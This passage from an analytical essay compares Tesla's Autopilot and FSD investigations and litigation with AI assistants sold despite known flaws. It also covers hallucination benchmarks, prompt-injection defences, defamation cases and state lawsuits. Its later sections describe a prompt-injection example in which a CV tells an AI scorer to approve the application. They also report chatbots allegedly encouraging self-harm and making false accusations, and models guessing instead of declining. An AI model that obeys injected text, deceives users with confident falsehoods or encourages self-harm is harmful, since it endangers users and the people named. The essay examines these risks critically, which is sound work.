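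These drivers had also satisfied Tesla's attention checks, which at the time relied heavily on detecting force on the steering wheel. A driver could pass by resting a hand on the wheel while looking at a phone. NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks with a system that drivers could use almost anywhere. Autopilot's steering switched off when drivers corrected it, whereas rival systems paused and then resumed. The agency thought this discouraged drivers from taking part in the driving. It also criticised the name "Autopilot" for implying that the driver is not in control.

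In its closing summary, NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do, and called the resulting misuse foreseeable. This is a strong finding about the design, although the sample includes only crashes and so omits drivers who saw the stopped vehicle and braked in time.

### A recall that strengthened the reminders

In December 2023 Tesla recalled more than two million cars, nearly all of its vehicles on US roads, according to Gavin, in *Feds Probe Tesla's Recall of 2 Million EVs Over Autopilot*. Tesla conceded that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse" and sent a software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the changes. Tesla made the alerts larger on two models and moved them closer to the driver's line of sight. It tightened the attention checks just after a driver turned Autopilot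 on and near traffic lights and stop signs off the motorway. Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost Autopilot for a week. Tesla also added a setting that let an accidental nudge of the wheel turn off cruise control along with the automated steering.

None of the five changes made the car better at detecting a stopped fire engine. The one-week suspension guarded against misuse, but most of the other changes were better reminders. Tesla had told drivers that the automatic steering was for motorways. It could have stopped the steering from engaging elsewhere, but it chose to supervise drivers more strictly on other roads.

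In April 2024, NHTSA closed the original investigation and opened an inquiry into the remedy. By early May it had counted 20 crashes of the same three types in updated cars. When its test centre covered the cabin camera, it found no difference in when the old and new software began giving warnings. The new setting for accidental nudges was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change it while driving.

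The 20 crashes don't show that the recall failed. Twenty in under five months is a much lower rate than the 216 crashes of these types that NHTSA had counted in roughly the year to August 2023, but the two counts probably aren't comparable, because the later one was preliminary and cars received the update at different times. NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly mileage with and without the remedy, which would help determine whether it reduced crashes. The agency does not appear to have announced a result by early December 2026.

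### Full Self-Driving when the cameras cannot see

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, leaving FSD to rely on cameras alone. The company added software to detect when glare, fog or dust was degrading the cameras' view and to alert the driver.

NHTSA opened an investigation of this software in October 2024. By March 2026 it had identified nine crashes, one fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect the poor visibility or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla started developing an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to the agency. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

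NHTSA then moved the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that usually precedes any recall, and widened it to about 3.2 million cars, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*. The agency defines the alleged defect as the failure to detect degraded vision and warn the driver. So although Tesla had already disclosed in the manual that cameras work poorly in glare, the agency still expects the car to warn the driver when that is happening.

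In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). The agency asked about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", whose contents are not public, and why a 2024 update changed the alert for degraded vision from red to yellow and removed the chime. That change is hard to reconcile with relying on drivers to respond quickly, though Tesla may have had test results to support it.

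The same letter lists 15 public statements for Tesla to explain. When someone posted that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that it "can operate in all conditions". When asked whether a driver could text while using it, he said yes, depending on the surrounding traffic. Drivers who believe Musk's replies will reasonably give the manual less weight. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, and no recall seems to have followed by early December.

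NHTSA opened a second investigation, which covers about 2.88 million cars (*Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025). It began with 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road, including 14 crashes (Reuters, 2025). In January 2026 Tesla got more time to answer some of the agency's questions because it still had 8,313 records to review by hand (NHTSA, 2026). This investigation also appears to be open.

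NHTSA closed a third case, about a feature that lets owners summon a parked car by phone. The incidents happened at low speed and injured nobody, and Tesla had improved how well the feature detected obstacles and blocked cameras. An update can therefore sometimes reduce known failures of learned components. In this case, the agency did not have to decide how well owners supervise the feature.

### The Benavides verdict

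On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in the Florida Keys when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a report from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网.

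The case went to trial on claims of defective design and inadequate warnings. Tesla argued that it had told drivers to stay attentive and that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let it run on a road it was not designed for. McGee testified that he had trusted the car to brake for an obstacle.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the losses at about $129 million, which made Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

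The split seems reasonable if Autopilot's design contributed to the crash. McGee was plainly careless, but Tesla could have foreseen that drivers would misuse Autopilot by looking away from the road, and it could have enforced its own rule limiting the system to motorways. Because McGee was pressing the accelerator, it is less certain that a better design would have prevented this crash.

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, which would reduce Tesla's total to about $172 million. Business groups warned that the verdict could stifle innovation (Kang, 2026, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers disagreed, arguing that liability gives companies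 a reason to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

The victims' side maintains that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety. Curley (2026) reports in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* that in November Tesla again blamed the driver's recklessness and denied that any defect had caused the crash. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

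### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla also argues that its systems make driving safer despite their limits. If so, that is a good reason to sell them before every known failure is fixed. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) reports recent Tesla figures showing that cars using FSD travelled 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions, those that set off an airbag. Tesla's estimate for the average US car was about 699,000 miles, so FSD appears to be seven or eight times safer.

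Reuters asked 11 traffic safety researchers to review Tesla's method of comparing crash rates, and ten considered it misleading marketing, according to Telegraph India's *Tesla's AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech*. Tesla counted airbag crashes for its own cars but used a federal rate that included less severe crashes for other cars. HeadTopics' *Tesla's FSD Safety Claims Under Fire* reports that an earlier claim of a tenfold advantage shrinks to about threefold if only airbag crashes are counted for both groups. The average Tesla is also 4.1 years old, compared with 12.8 years for all US cars, and newer cars have better safety equipment.

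Another objection is that Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on within the five seconds before the crash, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If FSD steers toward a barrier and the driver takes control six seconds before hitting it, Tesla counts the crash as manual driving.

Comparing FSD with manually driven Teslas removes the problem of the cars' age. The manually driven cars went about 2.1 million miles between major collisions, so FSD's advantage falls to between 2.4 and 2.7 times. But drivers choose when to use FSD, and mostly use it on highways, where crashes are rarer.

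To see how much this could matter, suppose that FSD has no effect on safety, and that every Tesla has a major collision once every 6 million miles on highways and once every 1.5 million miles elsewhere. If 90% of FSD miles but only 40% of manual miles are on highways, cars using FSD will average 4.6 million miles between major collisions and manually driven cars 2.1 million. FSD would look more than twice as safe even though it prevented no collisions. The real difference in road mix may be smaller, so some of FSD's apparent advantage could be real.

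### Independent studies of crashes and attention

Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, tried to correct Tesla's older Autopilot figures for differences in roads and drivers. The raw figures showed a crash rate about 43% lower with Autopilot than without it. After Goodall adjusted for the type of road, the rate was only about 10% lower, and after he also adjusted for drivers' ages, it was about 11% higher. These estimates are rough, because he had to infer the road mix and the drivers' ages from other data, but they show that reasonable assumptions can reverse the result.

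Insurance data do not depend on the carmaker's own counts. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, and its sister institute examined claims and police-reported crashes for Nissan and BMW cars. They found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Nissans with partial automation crashed less often, but this was also true on slower roads where drivers were unlikely to be using it. Other differences between the cars or their owners therefore probably explain part of the lower crash rate. Claims data also seldom record whether the system was on, so a small benefit or harm could easily go unnoticed.

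The institute has found much clearer benefits from automatic emergency braking, which comes with a collision warning and cuts rear-end crashes by about half. Automatic braking serves as a backup to the driver, and Tesla has begun using FSD this way too. Teslarati's *Watch Tesla's "guardian angel" FSD feature take over for collision evasion* (2026) describes a September 2026 feature that can turn FSD on if a driver seems inattentive or a frontal collision is imminent. There are no crash statistics for this feature yet.

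Other IIHS researchers observed 20 people who drove cars with driver assistance for about a month. Those whose systems could steer were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement at the end of the month as at the start. Once they were used to the system, they were 12 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

In a later study, 14 people drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot and received 3,858 reminders to pay attention, or about one every three miles. They usually responded within a few seconds, and escalated warnings became much rarer after the first week. The researchers concluded that drivers had learned to stop the warnings from escalating, which doesn't mean they had learned to watch the road. These samples are small, and because the participants knew that cameras were recording them, ordinary owners may be even less attentive.

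### What the crash records leave out

Unlike most takeover experiments, field studies can follow people for weeks as they get used to a system, and crash records include failures that drivers had stopped expecting. But crash records can't show how often drivers catch a failure, which a developer needs to know when deciding whether to rely on supervision. For example, 211 frontal crashes would mean that drivers caught 79% of failures if Autopilot had failed to handle a hazard 1,000 times, but 99.98% if it had failed a million times.

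The crash counts are incomplete. Tesla learns of crashes automatically mainly when an airbag or similar device deploys, and NHTSA found that airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. A crash can also destroy the antenna the car needs to send data. In the visibility investigation, Tesla described limits in its data labelling that NHTSA thinks could have led the company to under-report crashes. Many rival carmakers, however, hear about crashes mostly from customers, so Tesla's larger count partly reflects better detection as well as more use.

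Carmakers must report certain crashes to NHTSA but not the miles their systems drive. Two senators asked the agency to change this and objected that Tesla routinely redacts the details of its reports (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). In *Tesla's record month*, Lambert (2026) counted a record 236 reported Tesla crashes for July 2026, four of them fatal. Without the mileage, nobody outside Tesla can tell whether the risk rose or people used the systems more.

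### Watching the driver, limiting the road or moving the liability

UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, is the main international rule for driver assistance. It applies in the EU but not in the United States. The car must check whether the driver is engaged, using signs such as hands on the wheel and eyes on the road, and must escalate its warnings if the driver is not. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must stop itself. The regulation also prohibits manufacturers from misleading drivers about what the system can do and requires them to report on its safety in use.

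This monitoring addresses several of NHTSA's criticisms of Autopilot, but it doesn't repair the system, and a car can confirm only that a driver is looking ahead, not that the driver understands what is happening. Tesla renamed FSD "Tesla Assisted Driving" for Europe, and the Netherlands, Denmark and Belgium have given it provisional approval, according to Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*. In tests in Belgium and Denmark, cars had trouble with speed limits and road signs, and one drove onto a cycle path in Copenhagen. The Swedish outlet said an EU-wide vote might come in December 2026. The News International's *Tesla's FSD ‘32,000 lives saved’ claim challenged by experts* (2026) reports that Tesla's disputed safety figures helped it win Dutch approval.

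Regulators can instead restrict where a system will engage. UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane without constant supervision, lets the system engage only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate oncoming traffic. The NTSB recommended in 2017 that carmakers limit driver assistance to the conditions they designed it for, but NHTSA has not required this. General Motors and Ford voluntarily limit their hands-free systems to mapped highways.

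Limiting where Autopilot's steering can be used would probably have kept it off at the junction where Benavides died, but such a limit can't prevent failures in places where the system is allowed. In early 2024, Ford cars using BlueCruise, which has this kind of limit and also watches the driver's eyes, hit stationary cars on highways at night in two fatal crashes.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves legal responsibility for how a self-driving car drives to a company. The government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it, to a standard at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. The person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives while the system is on, but must take over if the car signals them to and gives them enough time. If they don't respond, the car must deal with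 that safely. Under an earlier law, the insurer compensates injured people first and can then recover the money from the manufacturer.

The government has planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027. Under the Act, companies can no longer blame the driver of an authorised car for missing a defect, so they have a strong reason to repair known defects or keep the car out of situations where they arise. The Act also makes it an offence to market an unauthorised car in a way likely to make people think it drives itself. But a system that needs constant supervision, such as FSD, cannot be authorised, so its driver stays responsible. A manufacturer that doubts its system can therefore keep most of the legal risk on drivers by continuing to require their supervision.

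## AI assistants and agents sold with published weaknesses

ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and similar AI assistants run on language models, which their makers acknowledge sometimes state false things as fact. Many assistants can also work as agents, which act for the user, for instance by clicking through websites or sending email. Makers acknowledge that agents have a second weakness, called prompt injection, in which an agent may treat text it reads during a task as an instruction. For both weaknesses, makers rely partly on users to check the answers or watch what the agent does. Unlike drivers who supervise Tesla's software, these users need no licence, even to ask medical or legal questions.

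### What specialists and ordinary users learn

Developers usually publish a system card for a new model, a technical report that describes how they tested it and where it failed. Specialists can also read posts about particular weaknesses. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains how the company uses automated attacks to test the agent in its Atlas browser, and acknowledges that an agent becomes a more valuable target as it does more for its user. OpenAI also wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

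Someone deciding whether to use ChatGPT is more likely to see an advertisement or a launch page. On its page for *GPT-6 Astra*, released in September 2026, OpenAI promised unrivalled speed, accuracy and judgement on the most demanding professional work. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI in June, describes advertisements in which ChatGPT helps run a 2,000-acre farm and social media posts that promote it for managing users' healthcare. It alleges that none of these advertisements or posts disclosed that ChatGPT can be wrong.

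Users get warnings inside the product. According to MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025), a judge found that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" a journalist that it sometimes gives inaccurate information. Specialists can find more detail than this general disclaimer provides. For example, the testing firm Artificial Analysis publishes separate scores for law, health and other subjects, so a hospital could compare models on medical questions before choosing one.

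### How often models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests how well models recall facts and whether they decline questions they can't answer correctly. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of questions a model answered wrong divided by the number it answered wrong, answered only in part or declined. A model that gets 60 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30 has a rate of 25%.

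In autumn 2026 the lowest rates were 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in its October post *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, and 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in its November post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

Opus and Astra can have these rates even if much less than half of what they tell people is false. If a model knows the answers to 97 of 100 everyday questions and guesses wrongly on 59% of the other three, fewer than two of its 100 answers will be wrong. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version, gave a hallucination rate of 2%, which could be compatible with a high rate on Artificial Analysis's test if the two measure different things.

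OpenAI also changed its figure on the day of the launch. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the page and found that the rate had been 4.2% about two hours earlier. The figure for the previous model fell from 12.2% to 9.4% at the same time. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the performance available to users. That may well be true, but an outsider can't tell from the page which number is closer to what users experience.

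### Whether guessing is a design choice

A model that is unsure can answer anyway or admit that it doesn't know. Which is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good that a right one does:

**minimum chance of being right = harm of a wrong answer ÷ (harm of a wrong answer + benefit of a right answer)**

If a wrong drug dose does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. For someone collecting quiz ideas, a wrong answer might do only a quarter as much harm as a right one does good, so the threshold falls to 20%. On a test that counts only right answers, the threshold is zero, so a developer who trains a model to do well on such tests teaches it to guess.

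Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Readers can use this score and the hallucination rate to work out roughly what each model did on 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |

(The rows don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.) Opus got about seven more questions right than Carbon and about 13 more wrong. Carbon is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, which is probably true of most medical and legal questions.

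Users of a model that rarely guesses get "I don't know" more often and miss out on some correct answers. Argon, which had the lowest guessing rate of the four, must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, because its net score was not among the top three. A model that declined every question would have a guessing rate of 0% and be useless. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the test, 1%, according to Artificial Analysis.

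The range from 4% to 59% is good evidence that developers have some control over guessing, although the comparison is imperfect because the models differ in knowledge and each rate covers a different set of missed questions. The ranking has also changed in ways that knowledge alone doesn't explain. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to a low hallucination rate, and the positions of OpenAI and xAI mainly to greater knowledge. A year later, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was guessing on half of the questions it missed. Models had meanwhile learned more facts, with the best accuracy rising from 56% in early 2026, as Artificial Analysis reported, to 67% in September.

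The warning "this assistant can make mistakes" covers both guesses and errors that nothing in the model signals. A developer can reduce guessing by training the model to decline more often, or could let a hospital set a stricter threshold for answering than a quiz writer. No threshold will catch the second kind of error, and even Argon made some. If a guess harms a user, a rival model that guesses less could serve as the safer alternative design, as the stronger bead did for Roberto Martinez. The developer would reply that the rival leaves more questions unanswered.

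### Why prompt injection may be permanent

Suppose a recruiter asks an AI system to score job applications, and one applicant's CV contains a sentence telling the system to approve the application. The system should treat that sentence as part of the CV, but it may follow it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C explains why this is so hard to prevent.

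Databases once had a similar flaw, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers solved it by sending commands and data separately, so that the database never runs the data. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark the CV as data and train the model to give priority to the recruiter, but these measures only make the mistake less likely. David C therefore regards prompt injection as a residual risk and advises buyers to beware of any product whose seller claims to stop it.

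Attackers also make a low failure rate less reassuring than it would be for a pedestrian detector because, unlike pedestrians, they try to fool the system and can keep changing their wording until something works. An attack with a 1% chance of success has a 95% chance of working at least once in 300 independent attempts.

OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams, which also never end. In a more hopeful part of its statement, quoted by Gizmodo, the company expected fast detection and repair to keep reducing the risk in practice. This seems reasonable for attacks that are detected. In its post, the NCSC is more pessimistic about the next few years, because SQL injection caused a decade of break-ins before better defaults made it rare, and developers are now adding language models to most kinds of software.

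### Supervising the agent or limiting it

OpenAI launched Atlas in October 2025 with protections of both kinds. Fortune (2025) describes a "Watch Mode", meant to keep users aware and in control while the agent works on sensitive sites, and a "logged out mode", in which the agent cannot access the user's account credentials. The table compares these with three other measures a developer could use.

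| Measure | What the user has to do | What happens if text on a website deceives the agent |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | Decide when to trust the agent | The agent goes ahead |
| Watch Mode | Follow along and step in | The agent goes ahead unless the user notices in time |
| Confirmation prompt | Judge each proposed action | The agent goes ahead if the user approves |
| Logged-out mode | Do anything that needs an account | The agent can't use the accounts |
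| Spending limit | Make larger payments personally | The user can't lose more than the limit |

Confirmation prompts, like browser warnings, appear when the user has to decide. But an agent that asks permission 20 times a day will ask about 7,000 times a year, and perhaps one of those requests will result from an attack. Doctors override most drug alerts, and agent users have less training and probably see more false alarms. If the agent writes the request itself, an attack that has manipulated the agent may also distort the wording, so conventional software should display the payee and amount of any payment.

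David C recommends putting most of the effort into conventional safeguards that restrict what the system can do. One simple rule is that a model reading someone's text should have no more power than that person. An agent that sorts email from strangers could then label an invoice but not pay it, because the user wouldn't let a stranger make payments. The Record reports that the rule's author expected it to "massively limit" what agents can do. It also can't stop a malicious email from distorting the agent's summary of the inbox. But a limit on payments works even when the user is asleep, so it should come before a prompt to the user in the order of measures. If the remaining risk is too high, David C suggests that the task may not suit a language model.

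From December 2027, the EU will ban the sale of products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, which could make following this advice close to a legal duty. Read strictly, the ban would cover every agent that reads outside text, because all of them have such a vulnerability. A more lenient reading is more plausible, since the rule refers to practical conditions and to the manufacturer's own risk assessment. Under that reading, an agent that can read strangers' emails and pay anyone would be hard to defend, but one that can pay only existing suppliers might be allowed. Regulators have not yet settled which reading applies. The ban may also not cover a chatbot that people use only through a website, and it does not cover false answers that no attacker caused.

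### Disclaimers in court

Mark Walters, a US radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT generated a false claim that someone had accused him of embezzlement. The claim appeared in a response to a journalist, Frederick Riehl. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI (Goldman 2025, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). The judge reasoned that someone in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, because Riehl had seen the disclaimers and knew from experience that ChatGPT could produce false information. Riehl established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false, and Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damages.

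Walters also argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product that it knew would produce falsehoods. The court rejected this argument because it would make a developer liable for every error, however careful the developer had been. That answers Walters's claim well, but it doesn't settle whether a developer should have made its model guess less. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done. A plaintiff today could at least compare rival models' error rates, although Goldman points out that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry's standard.

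Tedone (2026), a British media lawyer, doubts that disclaimers will remain effective as people trust AI more. If assistants are nearly always right, a reasonable reader may believe them despite the disclaimer.

A Delaware court has since declined to follow the Georgia decision at an early stage of a similar case. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the activist Robert Starbuck alleges that Google's AI tools falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes. Google argued that its disclaimers defeated the claim. In July 2026 the judge refused to dismiss it because the court had no evidence of which notices readers of the accusations had seen (Adams, 2026). The court assumed for now that Starbuck's allegations were true and decided only that the case can continue.

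Starbuck also alleges that he wrote to Google's legal department twice before the 22 statements he is suing over appeared. This could matter more than the wording of any disclaimer, because a general notice is a poor response to a defect that someone has already reported in detail. OpenAI knew only that ChatGPT sometimes produces made-up information, but Google, if Starbuck is right, knew that its tools were producing it about him.

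On 28 May 2026, a Munich court ordered Google to stop repeating false claims about two publishers in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. According to Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026), the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements because Google controls the system and the claims appeared in none of the cited pages. It also rejected the argument that users should verify what they read. According to PPC Land (2026), the judges worried that victims would otherwise have no legal remedy. Vetrugno writes that the summary carried no visible warning, but ASIS International reports that the court found a disclaimer insufficient. Google said it would appeal.

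### The state lawsuits

Besides false statements, Florida's complaint alleges that ChatGPT encouraged self-harm and violence and fostered dependence in teenagers. It claims both defective design and failure to warn. Eight more states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) filed separate suits on 14 October 2026. They want civil penalties and orders against misleading safety claims, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). Taylor, Friedman and Matelis (2026) note in *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* that the states did not wait for federal AI rules.

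Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* reports that OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It also offered to work with the states on industry-wide rules. In August it introduced a version for teenagers with stronger protections, so some of the allegations may concern an earlier version of the product. The advocacy group Common Sense Media found in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

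A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes is a weak defence to these claims. It tells users to check facts, but a teenager in a crisis is in no position to judge what the chatbot is encouraging. Idaho also alleges, in a filing quoted in Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*, that OpenAI's assurances about safety led people to rely on ChatGPT more. If so, the company's marketing reduced the caution its disclaimers were meant to produce.

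A weakness of Florida's design claim is that the alternative the state proposes, a chatbot "without the harm-causing features" and with more safety testing, is much vaguer than a tyre bead that a competitor already sells. The state also argues that ChatGPT is less safe than ordinary consumers expect, and that claim may not require a specific alternative. These are all allegations, and no court appears to have ruled on them by early December.

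### The case for selling them anyway

Developers have a good argument that flawed assistants are still useful. A programmer can run the code that an assistant writes, and a translator can correct its draft, so they lose a few minutes to an error. Withholding the assistant until it makes no errors would deprive these users of a helpful tool, possibly forever, because nobody knows how to remove such weaknesses completely. The argument is weaker where a partial fix exists, such as training the model to guess less or removing an agent's ability to make payments.

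Developers also argue that they need to release products early to find failures. Atlas gives this some support, since security researchers demonstrated attacks on it soon after launch. But OpenAI's own automated testing later found new types of attack, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved*. This suggests that a company can find some attacks without exposing the public. A limited release to volunteers, with no access to real bank accounts, might find many of the others.

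Company disclosures can't show whether relying on users works. A hallucination rate measures how often the model fails on a test, not how often people catch the failure. Users who never notice an attack on an agent may not complain about it. Trials with planted errors, like the one suggested for hospitals, would give better evidence. For agents, the developer could plant fake malicious instructions.

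Untrained users would probably do badly in such trials when they can't judge the answer themselves. Florida's complaint cites a study by Bean and colleagues in which people who used AI to diagnose themselves did no better than people without it. Two of the AI users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The AI correctly sent one to emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. Newer models may give better advice, but a patient who gets a wrong answer still has no way to recognise it.

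Disclosure protects third parties even less than it protects users. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, alleges that a Google AI Overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued it, and that customers then cancelled their contracts. The company is seeking more than $100 million, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Wolf River could not have protected itself by reading a notice. Its customers had little reason to check a claim that came with sources, although the company says those sources did not support it. Google was much better placed to prevent the harm, for example by withholding an accusation against a named company unless a cited page contains it.
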